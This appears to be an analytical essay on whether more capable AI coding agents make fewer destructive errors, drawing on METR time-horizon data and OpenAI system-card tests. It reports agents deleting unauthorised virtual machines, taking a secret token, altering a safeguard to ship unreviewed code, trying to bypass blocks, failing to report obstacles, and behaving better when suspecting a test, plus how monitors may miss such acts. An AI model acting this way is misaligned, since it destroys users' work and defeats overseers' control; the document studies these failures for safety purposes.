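In January, METR estimated that the leading models' horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These estimates depend on the choice of tasks. METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when it changed its task suite and testing software. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The first four rows of the table predate that correction.

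When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them. None was longer than 30 hours. With so few long tasks, the estimate for a strong model depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

In March, METR showed how failures on short tasks can affect time-horizon estimates. It changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, when it had really failed a few very easy ones. Those failures had flattened the fitted curve, which raised its predictions for very long tasks. Removing them made the curve steeper, so the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

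In November METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the task horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

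### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

With a constant hazard, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but measured gaps are much larger. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the full version of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%, a ratio of about 8. METR's March analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 implies similar figures.

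| Estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, for comparison | 12 hours | 3 h 52 min | 3.1 |
| Best public models, as Metavert reports | 12 hours | 1 h 30 min | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard curve | 12 hours | About 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, adjusted for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6 |

The last row shows that some of the gap may come from errors in the human times. METR estimates that four out of five individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that four out of five of its own time estimates, used for tasks nobody completed, fall within a factor of four. If a three-hour task is listed as taking one hour, an agent that fails it appears to have failed a one-hour task, which pulls down the 80% horizon. METR's adjustment for these errors is very uncertain, because it adds more noise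 to the data and then extrapolates backwards to estimate the result without noise.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's horizon, unless METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

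Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. METR reports that, on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts would have given identical results on only about 3% of tasks. Such a mix of easy and hard tasks can widen the gap by itself.

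This makes "80% success" ambiguous. It can mean that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, or that it succeeds on 80% of attempts across all tasks of that length. For a leading model of late 2025, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* calculates an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes by the first definition and five minutes by the second, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model, using the second definition, gave horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suggested that the two analyses disagreed because they treated tasks without measured human times differently.

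Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another irregularity when they reanalysed the results of 26 models. Tasks that took humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that took two minutes, though difficulty rose steadily outside that range. If this also holds in real work, giving an agent a five-minute job instead of a half-hour one may do little to prevent failure.

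A wide gap may therefore mean that some short tasks contain something a model reliably gets wrong. For example, an agent that can usually complete a day's programming could fail a ten-minute cleanup job if it mistakes a link for an ordinary folder.

The slope also affects how much a longer horizon reduces failures on tasks of a fixed length. Suppose a model's 50% horizon grows from 12 hours to 96, which takes a year if it doubles every four months. With a constant hazard, the failure rate on one-hour tasks would fall from 5.6% to 0.7%. With a slope of 0.6, close to the one METR's standard curve gives for Claude Opus 4.6, it would fall only from 18% to 6%. At that slope, a company that gave the agent more than three times as many one-hour tasks would see more failures in total than before.

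### What the trend implies about state errors

The longer the tasks an agent can complete, the lower the limit on its rate of fatal errors, meaning errors that make it fail the task. Suppose agents take 40 state-changing steps for every hour a human would need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed half of the tasks that take a human one hour, so it could have made at most about one fatal error every 58 steps. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 completed half of the 12-hour tasks, which lowers the limit to about one every 690 steps. Fatal state errors are a subset of fatal errors, so they must be at least as rare.

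If state errors used to cause a large share of failures, they must since have become rarer or agents must have become better at recovering from them, which supports the optimists. But a 50% success rate only limits how common fatal state errors can be, so the whole improvement could have come from better planning and programming. If one step in 1,000 had contained a fatal state error in both years, those errors would have ruined about 4% of the one-hour runs and 38% of the 12-hour runs, and agents could still have succeeded half the time at both lengths.

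The calculation also assumes that steps increase in proportion to human time. The newer agent may take fewer steps for the same work, for example by writing in one command what the older one wrote in ten. If it took only 10 state-changing steps per hour of human time, the ceiling on its fatal error rate would be about one in 170 steps, a threefold drop instead of a twelvefold one.

Mistakes also change the number of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation one. Many of an agent's steps may also change nothing. The agent that renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" took 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. In both cases, the time a human would need for the task is a poor measure of the agent's exposure.

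### What a pass leaves out

METR's published scores don't separate failures by cause, so writing a slow program and editing the wrong file both count as failures.

METR starts each run in a task environment set up for that purpose, so an agent may lose nothing by wiping a database and building a new one. On a company's server, the same shortcut could destroy the only copy of the customer records.

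An agent can also pass after deleting something that doesn't affect its score, as some did in the TRAVERSE safety audit. METR reviews suspicious runs for cheating and for agents that ran out of their text allowance, but it doesn't describe a general search for damage. Cheating is also a problem. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the scoring programs had passed.

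METR makes its tasks self-contained and clearly specified so that people and agents with no background knowledge can attempt them fairly. Work on real systems often has neither quality. At PocketOS, the important facts included an undocumented link between two environments and a token whose owner misunderstood what it could do. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later research that their performance dropped substantially when the work was scored as a whole. In January 2026, METR noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require the agent to operate a computer visually.

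*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models in the November tests remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. One possible reason for the gap is that training by trial and error works best where a program can check the answer, as Newsroom America notes. A program can easily check whether a website loads, but it is much harder to check whether an agent has preserved everything the user cared about, so training may improve agents less in that respect.

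### Repeating the same task

An average success rate doesn't show how reliably an agent completes any particular task, so researchers repeat each task and report pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If its success rate on a task is p, its pass^k is p^k, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. The similarly named pass@k is much easier to score well on, because only one of the k attempts has to succeed.

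Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores, which measure the chance of completing a task in all eight runs. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on each of ten tasks has a pass^8 of 43%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. The second agent is easier to manage because its user can find the task it fails in a trial and stop assigning it, while the first may fail even a task it completed in the trial.

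GPT-5's results on METR's roughly two-hour tasks resemble the second pattern. If it passed the mixed third of tasks half the time, its average success rate was 50% and its pass^8, the chance of passing a task on all eight runs, was about 33%. If every run had been an independent 50% chance, pass^8 would have been 0.4%. Most of its failures were therefore persistent, and repeating the run would not have fixed them. If a persistent failure comes from a false belief, the agent will probably form the same belief when it tries again.

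METR's March analysis also allows a small comparison between successive models. It lists six public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had failed at least once.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which of two options does worse | 0% | 0% |
| Finding a formula that fits data | 0% | 83% |
| Training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Getting GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
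| Predicting how results change with model size | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's damaged word table | 50% | 100% |

At these rates, the chance of three successes in a row, averaged over the six tasks, rises from about 3% for the older model to about 70% for the newer one. The newer model was more consistent as well as more capable. But the list leaves out tasks the older model had mastered, so the newer one had more room to improve than to get worse. Four of the six tasks also involve optimisation, which METR thinks Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually good at.

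The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability can improve slowly even while time horizons grow quickly. If an older model always failed a hard task and a new one succeeds 50% of the time, average performance improves, but the result of each run becomes as unpredictable as possible. The study appeared in February 2026, so it doesn't show whether the current generation of models is more reliable.

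Repeated-run tests are particularly weak at detecting state errors because every attempt starts from the same state. They measure how much the agent's behaviour varies, but a user's system also changes between runs. The ten successful repair jobs before the junction accident would have produced an excellent benchmark result, with no sign of the deletion to come.

### Long runs of simple decisions

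Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can keep track of one changing situation for a very long time. The agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees. Each decision is simple, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that a run can exceed 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Every model in the original test had runs that derailed after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a repetitive loop.

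Misreading a delivery schedule is an environment-state error. For example, an agent might see that a delivery is due on Thursday and assume on Thursday morning that the goods have arrived. When it can't find them, it might decide that the supplier has lost the order and buy the same stock again. Forgetting an order is a different fault, in which the agent loses a fact it once had. Because the decisions were easy, these failures are good evidence for the critics' view that an agent can handle every step and still fail over a long run.

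But the original results come from models available in early 2025, when the best 50% horizon on METR's tasks was about an hour. A newer model's higher profit would not show whether it makes fewer of these mistakes, since it might just choose better prices. Testing that would require comparing what the agent believed about its stock with what the simulation recorded, as Song and Cai did for other tasks. Mistakes in this benchmark also do limited damage. An agent that orders the same drinks twice wastes some money but can still sell the extras later.

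## Whether newer models take fewer destructive actions

OpenAI's tests suggest that its newer models destroy less of their users' data, although one model was clearly worse than its predecessor. These tests are more direct evidence than time horizons because they count harmful actions instead of failed tasks. However, OpenAI designed and graded the tests itself, and it sells the models.

### Overwriting the user's edits

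An agent's information about a project goes out of date when someone else changes the files. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a function and, while waiting, rewrites some text in the same file. When the agent next reads the file, it finds a change it has no record of making. It may treat the change as its own mistake and restore the older version. If the new text wasn't saved anywhere else, the developer loses it.

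OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company's Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits. It also warns that simple requests like "reset the branch" can lead to dangerous commands such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes.

OpenAI tried to fix this in training. Its Codex models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI added a second model that played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them. OpenAI then built a test to check whether the training had worked.

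OpenAI used the same training for the next two models, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The score for GPT-5.3-Codex comes from *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

| Model | Measures against overwriting that OpenAI describes | Destructive actions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | None | 66% |
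| GPT-5.1-Codex | None | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Training with conflicting edits | 75% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | The same training | 76% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | The same training, plus instructions in the harness | 88% |

The failure rate fell from 34% to 12% over five models. These rates are much higher than a user should expect in ordinary work because the test is designed to create conflicts.

### Training, instructions and general ability

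More than half of the 22-point gain came with GPT-5.3-Codex. For that model, OpenAI also added instructions to the command-line version of Codex for the agent to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI later confirmed that its earlier tests had included such instructions, so they may explain much of that model's gain.

The score rose by five points when OpenAI introduced the training. It also rose by five points in total across the two steps with no new measure (from 66% to 70%, and from 75% to 76%). If those two steps show the effect of general ability, the effect was small. But every step also brought a more capable model, and the scores don't include a comparison of the same model with and without the training, which would settle the matter.

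It's also unclear what the agents learned, because the reward depended only on whether the user's edits survived. An agent could earn it by tracking the files better, for example by rereading a file just before changing it. It could also earn it by following a rule never to undo a change it didn't make, which would protect the edits even if the agent didn't know where they came from.

The simple rule might not prevent other kinds of accident. The agent that deleted 48,218 files through junctions was wrong about where the links led, and wasn't undoing anyone's edits.

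### The step back with GPT-5.6

In July 2026, OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models, which from largest to smallest are Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company stopped relying on extra cautious instructions and trained the models to avoid overwriting while working more independently. The last column below divides the second score by the first to show how often an agent completed the task when it left the user's data alone.

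| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task | Completed, if it avoided overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% | 44% |

Sol overwrote data in 17% of cases, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases. With 100 cases per model, a gap of this size could easily be chance, but with 1,000 it almost certainly wouldn't be. The comparison may also be unfair to Sol if GPT-5.5 still had its cautious instructions.

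The three GPT-5.6 models are better evidence that more capable agents take fewer destructive actions. They belong to the same generation and probably had similar safety training, and the more capable ones overwrote less while completing more tasks.

A second test showed a clearer regression. OpenAI cut off past sessions between its employees and coding agents at a certain point, then had both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue from there. A language model with access to the original code simulated the computer system's responses to the agents' commands. A monitoring model then rated any misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Severity 4 applies only to behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

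OpenAI found that Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in a simulation. It saw a similar increase when it monitored its employees' real use of Sol, so the simulation probably didn't create the difference. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low but advised users to supervise the model, particularly on long runs.

OpenAI suspected that Sol was more persistent, especially at the highest reasoning settings, and noticed a stronger effect when a system's instructions encouraged the agent to keep going. This complicates the optimists' argument, because persistence can lengthen a model's time horizon by helping it finish long tasks, but can also make it more likely to force its way past an obstacle.

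In tests of whether agents ask for confirmation when a written policy requires it, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, scoring within two percentage points of it in every category.

### The case of the three virtual machines

In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user gave Sol permission to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's account. The agent looked for them in one namespace, a part of the system with its own list of names, and couldn't find them. Without asking, it cleaned up machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killing running programs and forcibly removing worktrees, which are working copies of a Git project. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

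The agent's only evidence was that three names were missing from one list. The machines could have been in another namespace, so this didn't show that they were gone or that the user had the names wrong. The agent may have concluded that 5, 6 and 7 were the machines the user meant, which would be an environment-state error, or it may have recognized that they were different machines and deleted them anyway. It overreached in either case, because the user had specified which machines it could delete.

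The agent was probably also wrong about what the machines held. The running programs were a sign that somebody was using the machines. Git normally won't remove a worktree with uncommitted changes unless the command includes a force option, so the command without that option would probably have protected the work on machine 6.

Either better tracking or more restraint could have prevented the damage. The agent might have found the right machines by searching the other namespaces, and it would have done no harm if it had stopped to report the missing names, even if it still believed something false. But this restraint works only if the agent notices that the request and the system don't match, and in the junction accident the agent saw no mismatch until the files were gone.

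The account is a summary by OpenAI's monitoring model, so it is better evidence of what the agent did than of what it believed.

### GPT-6 Astra and the role of chance

OpenAI repeated the simulation in September 2026 for a much more capable model, Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags at severity 3 or above for Astra in 54,218 tasks, and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same tasks. No flag reached severity 4.

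If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, each of the 107 flags would be like a coin toss. Each model would get 53.5 flags on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.2 (half the square root of 107). Astra's 34 is 3.8 standard deviations below that average. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about once in 4,000 times.

Both models may have been flagged on some of the same tasks. Any such overlap would strengthen the result, because those tasks don't help show which model is worse, and excluding them would make the split even more uneven.

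OpenAI later ran a similar comparison for GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model of the same generation as Astra.

| Newer model | Tasks | Flags for GPT-5.6 Sol | Flags for the newer model | Reduction | Chance of so uneven a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 73 | 34 | 53% | About 1 in 4,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50,319 | 66 | 42 | 36% | About 1 in 37 |

The calculation treats the flags as independent, but they may not be, since several tasks could come from the same project and present the same opportunity for a destructive action. If flags came in groups of three, the chance would be about 3% for Astra and 18% for GPT-6 Sol. The result for Astra is therefore fairly secure, while the one for GPT-6 Sol could be partly luck.

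Astra drew a flag about once in 1,600 tasks, compared with once in 740 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If users gave Astra a little more than twice as many tasks of the same kind as they gave GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models would draw the same total number of flags.

### What the flags measure

Bias in the monitoring is a bigger concern than chance. The monitor judges misbehaviour by reading the agent's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. But the monitor would have to catch Astra's misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's for the two models to misbehave equally often. OpenAI thinks highly destructive actions are usually obvious from the commands alone, so the bias should matter less for deletions than for subtler misconduct.

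Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. Its reasoning mentioned that possibility in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned it, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Excluding those tasks doesn't account for suspicions that Astra never wrote down.

A more serious limitation for the study of environment-state errors is that a language model simulated the system's replies. The simulation was fairly convincing, since a judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%. But accidents often depend on a fact that nobody in the conversation knows, such as the PocketOS volume's link to the live database. A simulator that also lacks that information can't reproduce the same hazard. Each model also only continued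 an existing session, so the test doesn't cover long runs in which an agent's own early mistakes lead to later ones.

The flags cover many actions besides destruction, such as disabling a monitoring system or uploading private data to an unapproved service. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 34 involved deletion, and none of its four published examples did. In one, while investigating duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages. In another, it changed a safeguard so that it could release unreviewed code.

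Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, a behavior that can make deletions possible. The PocketOS agent could delete the volume only because it had searched for a token and found one. An agent that searches for credentials more often can reach more systems, so it can do more damage if it acts on a false belief about any of them.

### Destructive actions in workplace tests

Another of OpenAI's tests counts destructive actions separately. It gives agents tasks in email, project management and other workplace applications, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items make it easy to mistake one thing for another. Every task has a safe solution. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to get the user's approval.

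| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions, no policy | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions, with policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All harmful outcomes, no policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All harmful outcomes, with policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Without the policy, Astra was much better than the older models at avoiding destructive actions. With the policy, which users get by default, neither Astra nor the older models took any, so written instructions reduced this kind of damage as much as a new generation of model did. The policy also reduced most other kinds of harm but didn't eliminate them. With it, Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Terra at avoiding unauthorised transactions and leaks of private data. It was clearly better than the older models at avoiding unauthorised messages to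 outsiders, at 1.4% compared with at least 6.6%.

Without the policy, Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, had the highest rate of destructive actions, although the differences were small.

An agent that scores 0.0% by taking no destructive action in 1,000 attempts could still have a true rate as high as about 3 in 1,000. A company that runs an agent 100,000 times a month would need to know whether the rate is nearer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and 1,000 attempts are too few to distinguish between them.

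### Whether ability or training explains the improvement

Results for GPT-6 Sol suggest that much of the recent improvement came from training in restraint. The model was about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and slightly worse at debugging research code, yet it drew 36% fewer severe flags. That is about two-thirds of the reduction OpenAI found for the far more capable Astra. GPT-6 Sol may still have improved at ordinary tasks that these tests don't cover, such as keeping track of files.

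Astra also showed more restraint than GPT-5.6 Sol in two other tests. In one, the agent runs into a barrier it should respect, such as a message denying it access. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the other, a second model blocks one of the agent's commands as unsafe. Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and Astra never did. The agent can already see the barrier or block in these tests, so a better score reflects more willingness to stop and is little evidence that the agent perceives its environment more accurately.

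Astra is more likely to stay within limits when people state them clearly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave it simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

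OpenAI came closer to testing false beliefs when it prepared "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. In 151 tasks, it gave them misleading hints, such as notifications that encouraged a false conclusion, to see whether they would check the evidence. It recorded no misbehaviour. In 49 other runs, it changed the environment or the agent's permissions partway through. The agents passed 45 of these, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. OpenAI considered the limits somewhat ambiguous in the other four.

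The agents did worse on long series of tasks in which the limits changed unannounced and they had to work out the new ones from records and earlier decisions. They went moderately beyond their task in 8.6% of runs with seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with twelve, for example by editing a shared document, but caused no severe harm. If every task carried the same risk as in the seven-task runs, the rate for twelve tasks would be about 14%. The risk per task may grow as a series gets longer, as critics would expect, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, so the difference could be chance.

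More time alone made little difference. Astra tried to get around barriers in 17.2% of runs with four minutes of simulated time and in 15.4% of runs with four hours.

### GPT-6.2 and unreported obstacles

The next generation changed less, and its results were more mixed. In its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI calls this "blocker deception" and discusses it in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

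The earlier trend was in the opposite direction. When OpenAI gave agents a question that normally requires a web search but removed the search tool, 77.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers did not acknowledge the problem, compared with 1.6% of GPT-6 Astra's.

Failing to report an obstacle is not a destructive action, but it can stop a user from catching an error in time. In the case of the virtual machines, if the agent had reported that the names were missing, the user could have corrected it before it touched anything. In the formula for expected accidents, such omissions lower the share of errors that someone catches. A model could therefore take fewer harmful actions in tests and still cause as many accidents if its users find out about problems later.

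The new Astra also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, according to a system card passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If this continues, good test results will become weaker evidence of how models behave in real use.

### False beliefs and overreach in the scores

None of OpenAI's scores separates actions based on a false belief from deliberate overreach. The overwriting test checks whether the user's data survived. The severity scale depends on how strongly a user would object, and a user would object just as much to an accidental deletion as to a deliberate one. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively. It lists carelessness with destructive actions as one of the results. An agent that doesn't check what is in a folder is careless, so the flagged actions probably include some environment-state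 errors.

A monitor that looks for misbehaviour in an agent's reasoning probably misses some destructive actions, because it will find nothing suspicious if the agent sincerely believes that it is emptying a temporary folder. OpenAI described the $HOME deletions of July 2026 as mistakes of this kind, and it isn't clear whether the monitor would have flagged them. If it wouldn't have, the fall from 73 flags to 34 is evidence about overreach, but almost no evidence about how often agents are wrong about the system.

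OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly distinguished honest mistakes from overreach. But OpenAI's results can't substitute for Anthropic's, because rates measured with different tasks, harnesses and monitors aren't comparable.

OpenAI already has much of what it needs to measure false beliefs. Its simulations start from a saved copy of the code, so the true state of those files is known. For each deletion, a grader could compare what the agent wrote about the target with what the target actually was, much as Song and Cai compared agents' logs with the true state of a task. The grader could then separately count deletions where the agent was wrong about the target and deletions where it was right but lacked permission. This method would still miss false beliefs about things outside the saved copy, such as which other services use a storage volume.

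## How run length, access and safeguards change the total harm

Users and companies decide how long an agent works without supervision and what it can access, so they control much of the accident formula. The best public data on these choices comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzes millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies run on Anthropic's models.

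### How long agents run unattended

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed. But the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

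Most use was therefore still in short bursts, but the doubling in users must have raised total exposure. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 reports that Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of GitHub projects showing signs of agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

Few of these steps can do lasting damage. Anthropic had Claude classify about a million actions by agents of all kinds and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share would be higher among state-changing steps alone, because the sample includes read-only actions. In a million actions, 0.8% is about 8,000, and if one in a thousand of those were based on a wrong assumption about the environment, there would be about eight irreversible mistakes.

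People also supervise complex tasks less than simple ones. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### Faster models and longer tasks

A better model may need less time for the same job. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a desktop computer. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. If both models change something equally often per minute, Astra makes about 47% fewer changes that could go wrong on each task.

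Shorter task times may not mean fewer actions. The times come from simulations of how fast the models respond, and a model can save time just by writing faster. Anthropic, for instance, sells a fast mode that makes Claude Opus 4.6 produce text 2.5 times as quickly, which shortens turns, but the same model still issues the commands. Counting state-changing actions per task would show how much of Astra's gain reduces exposure.

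Users can also fill the saved time with more tasks. If someone runs Astra for as many hours as they ran GPT-5.6 Sol, they get through about 1.9 times as many tasks, and exposure returns to its old level. Exposure rises above that level only if people run agents for more hours or run more of them at once.

The longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled in length while the product was also getting more efficient, which suggests that some users were giving it bigger jobs. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these figures predate Astra by months. Turn length is also a poor measure of exposure when one agent hands work to several others, because the turn gets shorter while the number of actions stays the same or grows. It would be better to follow the same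 users through a model upgrade and count the state-changing actions their agents take each week.

Anthropic also found that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. It concludes that existing models could already handle more autonomy than users give them. If so, exposure could keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving.

### Facts lost in summaries

Developers call summarising the older part of a log "compaction". OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, such as why a repair failed or how a component behaves. The risk of losing a detail grows with repeated summaries. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the fact that a folder is shared, the fact has about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries (0.95¹⁰).

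With Astra, OpenAI introduced another method in Codex. The agent keeps notes that carry over from one context to the next, and it can search the full text of earlier contexts. Once the agent writes down a fact, later summaries no longer have to include it. Searching protects less dependably against a wrong deletion, because the agent has to suspect that something is missing before it looks. Notes can also go out of date. If an agent writes on Monday that a folder contains nothing important, the note will still be there on Friday, even if a colleague has since added important files.

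Newer models also make better use of the text still in their context. In one test, a model must retrieve a particular passage from among eight nearly identical ones hidden in a conversation. On texts of roughly half a million to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. A model that can reliably read texts this long needs fewer summaries.

### Changes between a check and an action

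An agent with perfect memory can still act on outdated information if someone else changes the system after the agent checks it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The risk depends on how often others make changes and how long the agent waits between checking and acting.

Suppose colleagues change a shared folder at random, once every eight hours on average. If the agent checks the folder and deletes it two hours later, the chance that something changed in between is about 22%. If the agent waits only one second, the chance is about 1 in 29,000. If ten agents share the folder and each changes it that often, the two-hour risk rises to 92% and the one-second risk to about 1 in 2,900. The model's skill affects this calculation only in that a good model may choose to check closer to the deletion.

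The system can close the remaining gap by checking and acting in a single step. Many databases, for example, accept a command that deletes a record only if its version number is still the one the agent saw. Ordinary commands for deleting files don't include a check like this. For code, developers often give each agent its own copy of the project, so that conflicts appear when somebody merges the copies and can still choose which changes to keep. Separate copies of the code don't prevent conflicts in a database that all the agents share.

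Nobody seems to have measured how often real systems change between an agent's check and its action, so we can only guess how large this problem is in practice. In the 95 failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined, rechecking beliefs against the environment was one of the controls that would have applied to most of the errors, whatever had made the belief wrong.

### What each safeguard stops

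Some safeguards prevent a wrong command from running, and others make its effects reversible.

| Safeguard | How it limits damage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Blocks changes outside a chosen folder, and often network access | Wrong deletions inside the folder, and any command the user exempts |
| Credential for one environment | Other environments refuse the agent's requests | Wrong deletions in the permitted environment |
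| Preview | Lists what a command will delete | Valuable items that look worthless in a list, and later changes |
| Confirmation | Lets a person refuse | Mistakes by a person who shares the false belief or approves out of habit |
| Delayed deletion | Keeps deleted data for a set time | Overwritten data, and commands that bypass the delay |
| Separate backup | Keeps a copy that the agent can't reach | Work done since the last copy, payments and sent messages |

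A sandbox restricts what an agent can do even when the agent is wrong about its environment. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit those in a folder the user has chosen, and run commands within that limit. An agent that mistook `$HOME` for a temporary folder and tried to delete it would get an error message, provided the sandbox blocked changes to the home folder. According to Vaughan, none of the deletions that users reported in July 2026 happened with the sandbox or approval settings in place. This covers only reported cases, but it is consistent with how a sandbox works. However, one user of OpenAI's forum reported a loss in September when the agent did not have full access, though the cause is unclear.

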